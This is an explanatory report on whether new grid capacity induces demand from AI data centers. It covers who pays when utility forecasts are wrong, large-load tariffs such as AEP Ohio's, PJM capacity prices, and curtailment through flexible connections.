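This is plausible for hard problems, but for much AI use, the quality needed already seems to have levelled off. Demirer and colleagues found that most tokens came from models well below the best available. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization and only 17 cents for translation. Zhang and colleagues found that leading versions used for programming lost half their share of use within nine weeks as newer ones appeared, while those used for translation lost none. People who use AI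 for translation apparently have little use for a better model, though they could still translate more text as the price falls.

### Larger models and rival developers

Price has less influence on how much computing developers use for training, because they are competing to have the best model. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the training energy of 234 models listed by the research group Epoch AI. They multiplied the training time by the number of chips where developers had published both. For the other models, they calculated the time from the amount of computing, assuming that chips ran at 27 percent of their top speed.

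Researchers found that the energy used to train AI models has grown exponentially, although newer chips do far more computing per unit of energy. They suggest a *producer rebound*, in which developers use each gain in efficiency to train a larger model instead of saving power. The data fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because developers might have trained larger models anyway as investors gave them more money and larger models proved more useful.

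Competition gives AI developers a strong reason to keep training new models. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96 percent within a year, even though the model works as well as it did at launch. Newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of the lost share. A developer that stopped training would therefore lose most of its share within months.

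If each company responds to its rivals' capacity by adding more of its own, a single new data center could lead to several. Nobody knows how strong this response is, but suppose, for illustration, that there are only two companies and each adds 0.3 GW for every gigawatt the other adds. One extra gigawatt then leads to 0.3 GW more, then 0.09 GW, and so on, for a total of about 1.4 GW.

A company might even respond to a rival's new data center by building slightly less. In the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the market, a rival's improvement makes it less profitable for a company to improve its own AI model, as long as the company has less than about two-thirds of the market. But the fitted model covers only the profits from selling access to AI, and companies may also build because they expect much larger gains later or fear falling behind permanently.

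### Projects that would have gone elsewhere

When data centers fill a gigawatt of new grid capacity in one region, the effect on world demand depends on where they would otherwise have gone and what happens in the places they leave.

Suppose a region adds a gigawatt of grid capacity, and the data centres that use it would all otherwise have opened in other regions. If those regions have long connection queues, other developers will take the connections left free, and the world ends up with the full extra gigawatt of data centres. If chips are the bottleneck, nobody can fill those connections, and the world's total hardly changes. London's Great West Road filled with traffic in 1925 without emptying the old route, but new grid capacity has a similar effect only when more projects are waiting that already have money and chips.

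Cloud companies can also move work between data centers they already have. *Efficient Capacity Provisioning for Firms*, which models a company that sells computing from several regions, mentions Microsoft steering its internal customers to larger regions. Projects that a local cap blocks may likewise go elsewhere.

### How far the comparison with roads holds

Most urban roads are free to use, so only delay keeps drivers away, and widening a road reduces that delay. Companies charge for computing, however, so users will run an extra task only if it is worth at least its price to them. A company short of chips can also raise the price until demand matches its capacity.

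Demirer and colleagues found that the prices of closed AI models, which only their developer or its partners can sell, changed in fewer than 2 percent of weeks. They also found signs that open-source models run more slowly when customers ask for more tokens. When computing capacity is short, customers may therefore wait or run into usage limits, much as drivers sit in traffic. New capacity shortens the wait, and some people will then use AI more even though the price hasn't changed.

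Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI. Morand and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took 57 million chip-hours and 32.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Assuming chips rented for only $1 an hour and electricity cost $80 per megawatt-hour, the computing would have cost $57 million and the electricity $2.6 million, less than 5 percent of that. Halving the price of power would make computing only about 2 percent cheaper. So if new grid capacity attracts much more AI, it will be mainly because companies can connect sooner.

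Even faster grid connections may not add much while the chip and memory shortages the IEA describes persist. Money could also run short, because a developer has to earn back the cost of a model before customers switch to newer ones, and investors may stop funding the next model if it can't. By contrast, most of the people who would drive more if a congested road were widened already own a car.

More AI use also benefits the people who choose it, as extra driving does. *State of AI* gives the example of code that saves a programmer an hour for a few dollars' worth of computing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that competition between AI companies probably leads to too little investment in better models. A company gains partly by taking customers from rivals, which benefits nobody else, but this gain is smaller than the value customers receive without paying for it.

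That conclusion is based on the market price of computing, which may leave out part of what a data center costs other people. Suppose other customers on a tight grid use 10 GW at $50 per megawatt-hour, and a new 1 GW data center raises the price to $55. The data center pays $55,000 an hour for its power, while the other customers pay an extra $50,000 an hour. The data center can ignore that extra cost, much as drivers ignore the delay they cause others.

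But no one gains the time that drivers lose to delays, while much of the extra $50,000 goes to the owners of existing power stations. That money is a loss to the households that pay it, but not to the economy as a whole. Pollution, a higher risk of power cuts and spending on plant that later stands idle are losses to society. The case for charging data centers more is strongest where they cause those losses, or where regulators think it unfair for other customers to pay.

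Charging the full cost probably wouldn't reduce AI use by much. If it doubled the price of electricity for data centers, computing would cost about 5 percent more, and at price elasticities between 0.5 and 1, people would use about 2 to 5 percent less of it. Wiesner and colleagues propose taxes or caps to limit AI's energy use. By this arithmetic, a tax would have to be very high to hold energy use to the level a cap would set.

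A charge could still help the grid considerably if it were highest at the times and places where power is scarce. In the Eddington model of British road pricing, most of the relief came from drivers changing when and where they drove. Data center operators could move model training to other times and places more easily than most drivers can move their trips.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have measured how much total AI demand rises when a grid adds capacity. The estimates above measure how customers respond to the price of computing, but a grid planner mainly changes how soon a data center can connect. To use those estimates to predict the effect of new grid capacity, a researcher would also need to know how much sooner data centers would open, how many of them would otherwise have opened elsewhere, and whether rival companies would respond.

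Road researchers solved a similar problem with matched pairs of roads and with instruments such as old railway routes. Power researchers could look for regions where a steel mill or smelter closed and left a large grid connection unused. Comparing how fast data centers moved into those regions and into similar ones would measure the local effect of the spare capacity, including projects drawn from elsewhere.

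The effect of new grid capacity on the world's total computing use is harder to measure, because there is no comparison group. One possibility is to compare companies instead of places, looking at AI companies that happened to get power early and similar companies that had to wait. If the early companies ended up with more chips in total, the grid capacity would have increased their computing use, whereas if they had the same number of chips in different places, it would only have changed the location. Even if the early companies did gain chips, they might have taken them from rivals, so the world total might not have risen.

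Researchers know just as little about the energy that AI users consume outside data centers. A freight company that uses AI to cut its costs may carry more goods and burn more fuel. He and colleagues estimate that full adoption of AI would raise American energy use in factories and transport and slightly reduce it in commercial buildings. The net increase would be several times what the country's data centers use now, though most of the energy in these sectors isn't electricity. The estimate depends on rebound figures from earlier technologies because they found none for AI in these sectors.

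A planner therefore has no measured value for *s*, the induced demand per unit of new capacity. In the earlier example, a region with 2 GW of external growth needed 4 GW because *s* was 0.5. It would need 2.2 GW if *s* were 0.1 and 20 GW if *s* were 0.9. For a single region with spare power and a long queue in a neighboring region, *s* could be close to 0.9, even if chips are so scarce that building there adds almost nothing to total AI use.

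## Who pays when the forecast is wrong

Nobody has measured how much demand new grid capacity attracts, and connection requests are a poor guide to how much demand would come without it, so planners will often build too much or too little. When a company in a competitive industry builds too much, its owners lose money. But customers of a regulated electric utility usually can't go elsewhere, and regulators normally let the utility charge them for what it has built.

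### From a power station to a household bill

American states have traditionally given each utility a monopoly in its area. In return, the utility must serve everyone there at prices that a state commission approves. *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Utility Demand-Side Management Programs* (Eto, 1996) describes how commissions set those prices. They start from the *rate base*, the money a utility has invested and not yet recovered from customers. Prices cover the utility's running costs, a yearly repayment of part of the rate base (depreciation), and a percentage return on the rate base for lenders and shareholders.

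Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power station, spreads the repayment over 40 years, and is allowed to earn a 7.5 percent return. In the first year, customers pay $25 million in depreciation and $75 million in return. The return shrinks as they repay the investment, but over the 40 years they pay about $2.5 billion.

Suppose a utility's customers use 20 TWh a year and pay 8 cents per kilowatt-hour toward its fixed costs, or $1.6 billion a year. The example ignores fuel, which the utility buys only when customers use power. The utility forecasts 10 TWh of new demand from data centers and spends $6 billion on power stations and lines, which adds $600 million to its costs in the first year. The table shows what a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year then pays toward fixed costs.

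| Share of the forecast that arrives | Total use | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour | Household pays per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 20 TWh | 8.0 cents | $800 |
| All | 30 TWh | 7.3 cents | $733 |
| Three-quarters | 27.5 TWh | 8.0 cents | $800 |
| Half | 25 TWh | 8.8 cents | $880 |
| None | 20 TWh | 11.0 cents | $1,100 |

Everyone's bill falls if all the data centers arrive. If half never do, the household pays $80 a year more than it did before the utility built anything, and existing customers together pay an extra $160 million.

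Bills can also rise when the forecast is right. If the new equipment had cost $10 billion, adding $1 billion a year to fixed costs, the household would pay $867 even with every data center running. This is because each new kilowatt-hour would carry 10 cents of fixed costs, compared with 8 cents for each old one.

In practice, commissions divide costs less evenly than this among households, shops and factories, partly according to how much electricity each group uses at the peak. Those decisions can protect households or raise their bills.

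### Why utilities prefer to build

*Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) models a monopoly whose regulator limits its profit to a percentage of its capital. If that percentage is higher than the cost of raising money, each extra dollar of capital adds to profit, so the firm uses more capital than would minimize its production costs. It may also expand into other regulated markets at a loss.

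Suppose investors would accept a 6.5 percent return and the commission allows 7.5 percent. A $1 billion power line then earns the owners an extra $10 million in its first year. The utility might avoid the line by spending $400 million to help customers use less electricity. But if the commission only reimburses that expense, the owners earn nothing from it, so they do better if the utility builds the more expensive line.

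*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) cites four studies from the 1970s that found electric utilities invested too heavily in capital. The incentive to overinvest disappears if the allowed return falls below the cost of raising money, which happened to many utilities around 1980, when interest rates were very high. Eto estimates that 40 to 80 percent of utilities' costs are fixed, so they also have a simpler reason to want growth: almost any extra sale between price reviews adds to profit.

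Road officials had their own motives for leaving out induced traffic, but they had no shareholders. A utility's shareholders earn a return on its investments, and the utility needs a forecast of rising demand to justify them. High forecasts also benefit construction firms and turbine makers, which are paid for a new plant whether or not anyone uses it. Data-center developers gain when a utility builds early and its other customers carry the risk. Where a grid operator buys capacity according to its forecast, a high forecast also raises the income of existing power stations.

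Commissions check utilities mainly in *rate cases*, hearings at which consumer advocates and large customers can challenge the utility's costs. A commission can bar a utility from charging customers for spending it judges imprudent. By Eto's account, American commissions disallowed more than $20 billion of such spending after nuclear plants ran far over budget, and many utilities came under severe financial stress.

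A commission that reviews a plant after the utility has built it can only decide who pays. Commissions also generally ask whether a decision was reasonable given what the utility knew at the time, so customers usually pay for honest forecasting mistakes.

### Five reactors in Washington State

In the 1960s the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams, expected the Pacific Northwest to run out of good dam sites by 1975. In 1968 Bonneville and its customers announced a plan for two coal plants and 20 nuclear plants, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency formed by local public utilities, set out to build five of the reactors.

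The forecasts came from a committee of utilities that added up its members' own estimates and checked only the arithmetic. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988) later examined them. When a company proposed sites in several utilities' areas, each might count the whole project, just as duplicate requests from data-center developers inflate queues today. Some utilities ignored the effect of price on demand. Bonneville prepared the forecasts for many of the smaller utilities, then cited the committee's total when it warned the region of shortages.

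The SEC compared the forecasts with what happened. The table shows successive forecasts of average demand for the year 1981–82.

| Forecast made in | Average demand in 1981–82 |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 19,199 MW |
| 1977 | 17,789 MW |
| 1980 | 16,993 MW |
| 1981 | 16,105 MW |
| Actual | 15,105 MW |

In 1974 the committee expected demand to grow more than 5 percent a year from 1978–79 to 1981–82, but it grew less than 1 percent. The sales documents for the last two reactors' bonds included each new forecast without pointing out that the forecasts kept falling or that actual use was lower still.

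Some people had warned that the forecasts were wrong. A study for the city of Seattle predicted in January 1976 that customers would use less power as it became more expensive, and that conservation could meet much of the city's future need. In July the city council voted to stay out of the last two reactors, but 88 other public utilities agreed that month to pay for them. Consultants had just told Bonneville that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear power, but Bonneville held back their report until October. The public utilities answered to their own boards or city councils, so no state commission reviewed their decision to pay for the reactors.

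Costs were an even bigger problem than demand. The estimate for all five reactors rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. According to the SEC, the agency's staff thought its fiscal 1981 budget had only a 20 percent chance of being enough. That November they estimated it would rise by another $4.4 billion, but managers rejected the estimate and announced an increase of $1.38 billion. By March 1981 the agency had borrowed $2.25 billion for the last two reactors, the amount it had originally estimated it would need to finish both, but one was only 16 percent complete and the other 11 percent.

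The agency abandoned those two reactors in January 1982. The 88 utilities had signed "take-or-pay" contracts that required them to pay even if the reactors never ran. OPALCO's *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle* puts the small cooperative's share at $45 million over 30 years, enough to raise its members' rates by 60 percent. But in June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal power to make such promises, and the agency defaulted on the $2.25 billion. It was then the largest municipal bond default in American history. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

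The first three reactors had a different kind of contract. Bonneville had promised to cover their debts from the rates it charged utilities across the region, and courts upheld that promise. Bonneville's rates rose more than sixfold between late 1979 and late 1983. Only one of the three reactors ran. Customers paid $87 million in 2020 toward the debt on the other two, and will keep paying until 2044.

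Investors paid for the forecasters' mistake in one case and customers paid for the same mistake in the other, depending on whether the contracts held up in court. Financial History, a magazine, suggests that a more rigorous forecast might have shown that the last two reactors were unnecessary. That seems right, but a better forecast would not have made the other three cheap. The SEC attributed the default to the court rulings. High forecasts got the reactors started, and rising costs and weak demand then made the utilities unwilling to pay for them.

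### Conservation as a source of power

Congress responded before the default with the Northwest Power Act of 1980, which required Bonneville to acquire cheaper resources, particularly conservation, before it could buy power from new nuclear plants. The Act also created what is now the Northwest Power and Conservation Council to prepare a 20-year plan and review it regularly. The Council's *Energy Efficiency as a Resource* explains that conservation gets a 10 percent cost advantage over other resources. If a new plant would supply power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a program that saves it at 5.4 cents can still be chosen.

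The Bonneville Power Administration spent $1.79 billion on conservation between 1980 and 2000 and saved about 775 average megawatts, according to its *A Legacy of Conservation (1980–2000)*. An average megawatt is one megawatt drawn continuously for a year. The savings were nearly as much power as the region's one completed Supply System reactor generated, and that reactor cost $3.2 billion to build. The comparison leaves out what customers spent on conservation and what the reactor's fuel and staff cost.

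The Regional Technical Forum (2026), which tracks these savings for the Council, puts the region's total over 45 years at 8,247 average megawatts, more than half of the growth in demand since 1980. The yearly figures include savings from building codes, appliance standards and utility programs. Some customers would probably have bought efficient lights and heaters anyway, so it is hard to estimate what a program saved, just as it is hard to estimate how much traffic a road induced. Even so, the total is so large that conservation must have replaced several power stations.

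Other states adopted the same approach, which they called *least-cost planning*. Utilities had traditionally forecast growth, built to meet it, and justified the cost to their regulators afterward. Least-cost planning required them to seek approval in advance and compare new power stations with ways to reduce demand. Eto describes the change as treating demand growth as a result of the plan instead of an input to it, which is the difference between demand management and predict and provide.

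Utilities offered rebates on efficient equipment, free energy audits, and lower rates for customers who would cut back when asked. Their spending on these programs tripled from $0.9 billion in 1989 to $2.7 billion in 1993, about 1 percent of their revenue. By 1994 the programs had cut potential summer peak demand by 7 percent and yearly electricity use by 2 percent, according to Eto and Hirst.

The economists Joskow and Marron questioned those savings in 1992, arguing that utilities had left out administrative costs and what customers paid, and had relied on engineers' assumptions instead of measurements. Eto and colleagues then reviewed 40 of the largest programs for businesses and counted all of those costs. The programs saved power at an average of 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the cost of the generation they replaced, though individual programs ranged from under 2 cents to over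 10.

Regulators also had to make conservation profitable for utilities. Some let a utility keep a share of the net savings. Others used *decoupling*, in which the regulator sets the utility's revenue in advance and adjusts prices later, so that revenue doesn't depend on how much power the utility sells. Several utilities doubled or tripled their conservation programs once they could profit from them.

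Many programs shrank in the mid-1990s, as states prepared to let customers choose their electricity supplier. *Demand-Side Management at a Crossroads* (Geller, Nadel and Pye, 1995) described utilities cutting programs because they expected competition. A utility that included the cost of rebates in its prices risked losing large customers to a cheaper rival. Once a utility sold its power stations and kept only the wires, it could no longer weigh conservation against building a new station. Ohio and several other states in the PJM grid took this route, and AEP Ohio now delivers power without owning the plants that generate it.

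### Making large customers commit

In the first example, households paid for what the utility had built to serve data centers that never came, because those customers hadn't committed to anything. A *large-load tariff* requires very large customers to commit by setting special terms for them, usually including a minimum payment, a long contract, a deposit and a fee for leaving early.

Suppose the data centers in that example had signed contracts for the full 10 TWh and then used only half. If they had to pay fixed costs on at least 85 percent of the contracted amount, the utility would spread its $2.2 billion over 28.5 TWh instead of 25. The household would pay $772 instead of $880, which is still less than before the utility built anything.

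The protection ends with the contract. If the data centers left after 12 years, customers would have repaid only $1.8 billion of the $6 billion investment, and the other $4.2 billion would still be in the rate base. Unless new customers took over the capacity, the remaining customers would have to pay that balance. The contract offers little protection if the company that signed it goes bankrupt, which is why utilities ask for a deposit or other security. And as happened with the Washington utilities, a court may not enforce a promise to pay for power that nobody uses.

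Lindemann and Haynes (2026), in *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*, report that state regulators approved 29 of these tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 between 2018 and 2024. By the end of March 2026, there were 51 approved and 26 proposed tariffs or service rules across 36 states. The threshold for counting as a large customer was 25 MW or lower in nearly all the tariffs approved before 2025, but between 50 and 150 MW in about two-thirds of those approved in 2025.

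Tariff terms vary widely. The consultancy E3 calculated what the same hypothetical 25 MW data center would pay under several tariffs and found large differences (*Large Load Tariff Whitepaper*, 2026). Developers who already apply to several utilities at once have a reason to choose the one with the weakest terms, so a state may do better with a single standard. Pennsylvania's commission has proposed a model tariff with contracts of at least five years and a minimum payment of 80 percent.

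Other states took up the question in 2026. New York's commission began a review in February of how large customers connect and what they should pay. Missouri's governor ordered an investigation in January, and California's commission has until January 1, 2027, to report whether data centers are shifting costs to other customers.

In September, Texas's utility commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The fee would have been an effective test of developers' commitment, because a developer who gets a deposit back loses only the temporary use of the money.

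Microsoft has proposed its own tariff in Nevada, under which large customers would pay for equipment built specifically for them and the standard charges for the rest of the grid (Wilden, 2026, *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*). That would work well for a line to a single site, but it is much less clear who would pay for a power station that a utility needs because ten data centers arrived at once, since the station would also serve everyone else.

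People in the industry told Martucci (*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, 2026) that the way utilities earn profits is also complicating attempts to weed out speculative projects. Averch and Johnson's model would predict this, because a shorter list of customers justifies less investment.

### What happened to AEP Ohio's list

In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing new data centers in central Ohio while it studied the effect on its grid, according to Power Magazine. It proposed a data center tariff in 2024, and the state commission approved a version of it in July 2025. Data centers larger than 25 MW must now sign 12-year contracts. They must also pay for at least 85 percent of the power they say they need, according to Insurance Journal (2025). New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* adds that this minimum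 rises over the first four years. A customer that leaves early owes three years of payments, and one without strong credit must put up security worth half its minimum charges.

The often-quoted fall from 30 GW to 13 GW was only the first stage. The 30 GW was interest from 50 customers who had made no formal request under the new rules. The utility gave them 45 days to submit one and pay a fee, and it received requests for 13 GW at 36 sites. By February 2026, after the utility had studied those requests and offered contracts, customers had signed for only 5.6 GW, less than half of the 13 GW.

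AEP Ohio presents the decline as proof that it has removed speculative projects. Some real projects may have left too. But a developer who won't pay a study fee probably wasn't close to building, so most of the first 17 GW was likely speculative.

In addition to the 5.6 GW, the utility had signed contracts for 12.2 GW before the tariff took effect, which brings the total to 17.9 GW. Those earlier contracts make up more than two-thirds of the total, and a contract under the old terms is weaker evidence that a data center will open.

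Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had backed a rival plan with a 50 MW threshold, lower minimum payments and easier exits, according to News From The States. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's official consumer advocate, says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the plan would have moved more costs onto households. An association of manufacturers supported the plan and has since appealed to the state's Supreme Court. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports the association's argument that the utility singled out one industry and gave regulators no concrete evidence for the 30 GW. The manufacturers had a point about the evidence, given how quickly the figure shrank, but that doesn't make the tariff a mistake, since it exposed the weak requests.

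### Do data centers raise other people's bills?

Utilities argue that data centers lower bills by sharing the cost of the grid. *Large Load Projects and Tariffs*, a list from the Edison Electric Institute, the industry's trade association, includes a data-center project in Piketon, Ohio, whose developer will pay $4.2 billion for new transmission. It also mentions a settlement that would cut AEP Ohio's distribution rates by about $1.22 a month for the average household. Neither example shows that data centers lower the whole bill, because distribution is only one part of it and a developer's payment for its own line doesn't help cover the cost of other lines.

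Better evidence comes from a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, which compared American states between 2019 and 2024. After inflation, average prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew faster. This matches the first example when a utility has spare capacity or can add capacity cheaply. But cheap power also attracts large customers, which would produce some of the same pattern. And a state that absorbed growth easily in those years may not be able to do so again once its spare capacity is gone.

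In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's auditors concluded in 2024 that data centers were paying their share of costs under existing rates. But they also estimated that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because the system would need so much new generation and transmission.

Customers in the PJM grid have already started to pay. PJM holds auctions in which owners of power stations promise to be available in a later year, and all the winners in an area generally receive the same price. For most of the region, that price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024. It rose to $269.92 for the following year, and then to $329.17, the maximum allowed. If a supplier passed on the full price, the yearly share of a household responsible for 2 kilowatts of the system's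 peak would rise from about $21 to $240.

PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and forecast data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction for 2025–26. Power station closures also raised the cost, as did PJM's decision to count on less output from the remaining stations in extreme weather. The monitor assumed that supply would have been the same without data centers. Even so, a very large effect is plausible, because when supply is this tight, a little extra demand raises the price paid to every power station.

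PJM buys capacity to match its forecast, so customers pay to supply the data centers in that forecast whether or not they open. The Ohio manufacturers say that inflated forecasts are already raising consumers' bills. AEP Ohio now sends PJM its reduced list of data centers for use in planning transmission, and more accurate lists from every utility would help keep the auction price down.

Large-load tariffs can do little about the rest of the increase. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit, told Utility Dive that many states have yet to decide how to divide the costs of serving large customers, and that other customers' rates could still rise. Even if Ohio's data centers pay for every power line built for them, they compete with households for the same power stations, and both pay the higher auction price.

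## Connecting data centers that cut their use at peak hours

Data centers compete with households for power stations only in the hours when the grid is close to its limit. If a data center cut its use in those hours, the grid could serve it with power stations that stand idle for most of the year. *Curtailment* is a cut in use that the grid operator calls for. Under a *flexible connection*, the customer agrees to curtailment, usually in return for getting power sooner.

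### Why most hours have room

Planners can see how much generating capacity sits idle by sorting the 8,760 hours of a year from highest demand to lowest. The resulting *load duration curve* drops steeply at first, because only the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings come near the peak, and then slopes gently through thousands of ordinary hours. In the Duke University study *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) drew these curves for 22 areas that together account for 95 percent of American peak demand. Average demand in those areas ranged from 43 to 61 percent of the peak.

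Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW, and 10 GW of new data centers want to run day and night. (The numbers are invented.)

| Hours in the year | Demand before | Demand with data centers | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 GW | 108 GW | 8 GW |
| 35 | 94 GW | 104 GW | 4 GW |
| 8,715 | 90 GW or less | 100 GW or less | none |

The data centers would lose 80 GWh in the first 10 hours and 140 GWh in the next 35. The total of 220 GWh is 0.25 percent of the 87,600 GWh they could use in a year. They would lose the same amount by shutting down completely for 22 hours, but these cuts would be partial and spread over 45 hours.

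### The Duke estimate

Norris and colleagues did this calculation with real hourly demand from 2016 to 2024. They assumed that the grid in each area could serve demand up to the area's summer record in the warmer months and its winter record in the colder ones. They added the same new load to every hour and counted any energy above the limit as curtailed. They then found the amount of new load at which curtailment, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen share of the energy the new customers could use.

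At 0.25 percent, the 22 areas had room for 76 GW of new demand, about a tenth of the country's peak. The new customers would have to cut their use in 85 hours of an average year, typically for 1.7 hours at a time. They would keep at least half of their power in 73 of those hours and at least three-quarters in 50.

The table shows results for all four curtailment levels the study tested. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, is the extra curtailed energy divided by the extra load.

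| New load | Average curtailment | Hours with some cut | Equivalent full-shutdown hours | Full-shutdown hours per added GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 GW | 0.25% | 85 | 22 | 22 |
| 98 GW | 0.5% | 177 | 44 | about 120 |
| 126 GW | 1% | 366 | 88 | about 240 |
| 215 GW | 5% | 1,848 | 438 | about 930 |

The grid quickly runs out of room for these data centers. Each gigawatt beyond the first 76 causes more than five times as much curtailment as the average gigawatt before it, partly because it forces deeper cuts on the data centers that connected earlier. Similarly, drivers who join a busy road delay everyone already on it.

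The PJM grid, where developers most want to build, also lacks enough room. The study found room for 13.3 GW there at 0.25 percent curtailment and 23.6 GW at 1 percent. PJM forecasts that data centers will add 30 GW to its peak between 2024 and 2030, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Even if that forecast is a third too high, PJM would need either new power plants or much more than 22 hours of curtailment.

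Some of the study's assumptions understate the room on the grid. Grids keep spare capacity above their highest recorded demand, and data centers don't draw their maximum in every hour. Other assumptions overstate the room. The study assumes that the grid can serve a summer or winter peak even in spring and fall, when power stations close for maintenance, and it leaves out transmission limits and the time that power stations need to start up. Norris and colleagues call the result a first-order estimate and warn against concluding that the country needs no new peaking plants or grid expansion.

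Existing power plants would also have to burn more fuel in ordinary hours. Running all year, 76 GW of data centers would use about 660 TWh, over a third more than all the world's data centers used in 2025. In 2025, Christopher Knittel and colleagues at MIT modeled three American regions and found that flexible data centers lowered the cost of running the grid but could raise emissions where steadier demand favored coal.

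### What idle chips cost

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. With a fifth more for cooling, one megawatt runs about 650 chips. In 2025, cloud companies charged from about $2 to about $7 an hour per chip, with some of the largest providers at the top of that range. At $2, idling a megawatt of chips costs $1,300 an hour, or about $29,000 for 22 hours. At $7, the same 22 hours cost about $100,000.

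The alternative is to build a power station that runs only at peaks. The US Energy Information Administration estimated in 2024 that a large gas turbine for this purpose cost about $836 per kilowatt. If customers pay 10 percent of that in the first year, as in the earlier example of a regulated utility, each megawatt costs them about $84,000 that year, before fuel and staff. Turbine prices have risen steeply since that estimate. In PJM, the capped auction price of $329.17 per megawatt per day comes to about $120,000 per megawatt a year.

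So curtailing the first 76 GW is much cheaper than building power stations to supply it if computing is worth $2 per chip-hour, and costs about the same if computing is worth $7. Curtailing the next 22 GW, for about 120 hours each, would cost $156,000 per megawatt even at $2 per chip-hour. Idling chips is therefore a good substitute for building power stations only up to a point, unless data centers can cut their power without losing as much computing.

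Developers have a different reason to accept curtailment. Norris and colleagues cite utilities that report waits of seven to ten years for a connection. A developer that connects three years sooner gains about 26,000 hours of computing and gives up 22 hours a year.

Flexible connections can also induce demand. Because they shorten the wait to connect, a region that offers them may attract data centers that would otherwise have opened elsewhere or later. The region's yearly electricity use will then rise, even if flexible connections limit its peak.

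Higher power prices alone would rarely lead operators of AI data centers to cut their use. If a megawatt of chips earns $1,300 an hour, the operator gains by switching them off only when electricity costs more than $1,300 per megawatt-hour, about 25 times an ordinary price. Bitcoin miners respond to prices much more readily because electricity is most of their cost. Norris and colleagues cite one company that made more money in one month from cutting its use in Texas than from mining. To get AI data centers to cut their use, a grid operator probably needs a contract or a rule.

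### How a data center cuts its use

Training is the easiest work to postpone. The software regularly saves a copy of the model in progress, so an operator can pause a run and resume it later. But the chips in a large run work in step, so slowing some of them holds up the rest, and the operator usually has to slow or pause the whole run.

Operators can also move work to another site, which works best when the two regions peak at different times. In the Duke study, 92 percent of California's curtailment hours fell in winter, while 92 percent of those at Arizona Public Service, a large utility in the next state, fell in summer. But the second site needs spare chips, and a company loses money all year on chips it keeps idle.

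Slowing chips loses less computing than switching them off for the same power savings. The power a chip uses for its calculations is roughly proportional to its frequency multiplied by the square of its voltage. Lowering both by 10 percent cuts this power by about 27 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73) but slows the chip by only about 10 percent. Each megawatt saved this way therefore loses little more than a third as much computing as one saved by a shutdown. Chips can't lower their voltage indefinitely, so this works only for modest cuts.

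Batteries and on-site generators let the computing continue while the site draws less from the grid. To cover a cut of 40 MW for 1.7 hours, a site needs 68 MWh of batteries. Many sites already have diesel generators for power failures. Some operators can also cool a building in advance so that the cooling system uses less power at the peak.

### Trials

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2012 that data centers could typically shed 10 percent of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Recent trials with AI chips have achieved larger and faster cuts. In Phoenix in 2025, software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25 percent for three hours while keeping the quality of service within agreed limits. The software slowed or paused jobs that users had marked as flexible.

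In December 2025, Emerald AI and Britain's National Grid tested the software on 96 Nvidia chips in London. Over five days, they sent the site more than 200 simulated grid requests. Enlit World's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management* reports that the cluster reached the requested power level every time. It cut its power by up to 40 percent in under a minute while critical work continued, and once cut 30 percent in about 30 seconds. Some requests lasted up to 10 hours.

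These are good results, but the London cluster probably drew less than 200 kilowatts. Nvidia is applying the lessons to Aurora, a site of almost 100 megawatts in Virginia, which would test them at a scale that matters to a grid. Norris and colleagues report that Google has reduced non-urgent computing during real grid emergencies in several American regions, Europe and Taiwan, but they don't say by how much.

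The cuts in the trials were also smaller than the deepest ones in the Duke estimate. A 25 percent cut, as in Phoenix, would have been enough in 50 of the 85 hours. In 12 others, the new data centers would have had to give up more than half of their power, which would have required batteries, generators or a much larger share of work that could wait.

National Grid estimates that Britain's data centers could return more than 2 GW to the grid out of 6 GW expected by 2030. The estimate assumes whole sites can do about as well as the 96 chips did, but a site busy with urgent customer requests probably can't.

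### Where curtailment can fail

Data centers can't postpone answering requests to an AI model until the evening, because users won't wait that long. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate by EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, that running a model takes 60 percent of its yearly energy and training it takes 30 percent. If AI companies use more of their chips to answer requests, less of their work will be easy to postpone. Companies that rent out data center space must also persuade each tenant to accept the cuts and agree on how to divide the payment.

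A grid with plenty of power stations can also lack a strong enough line to a particular suburb. That line may be overloaded on a mild day when another line is out of service, and the Duke method doesn't count such hours. A data center there might have to cut its use both at the regional peak and whenever the local line would be overloaded. Planners have to simulate the flow of power through the network for each site to find out how often that would happen.

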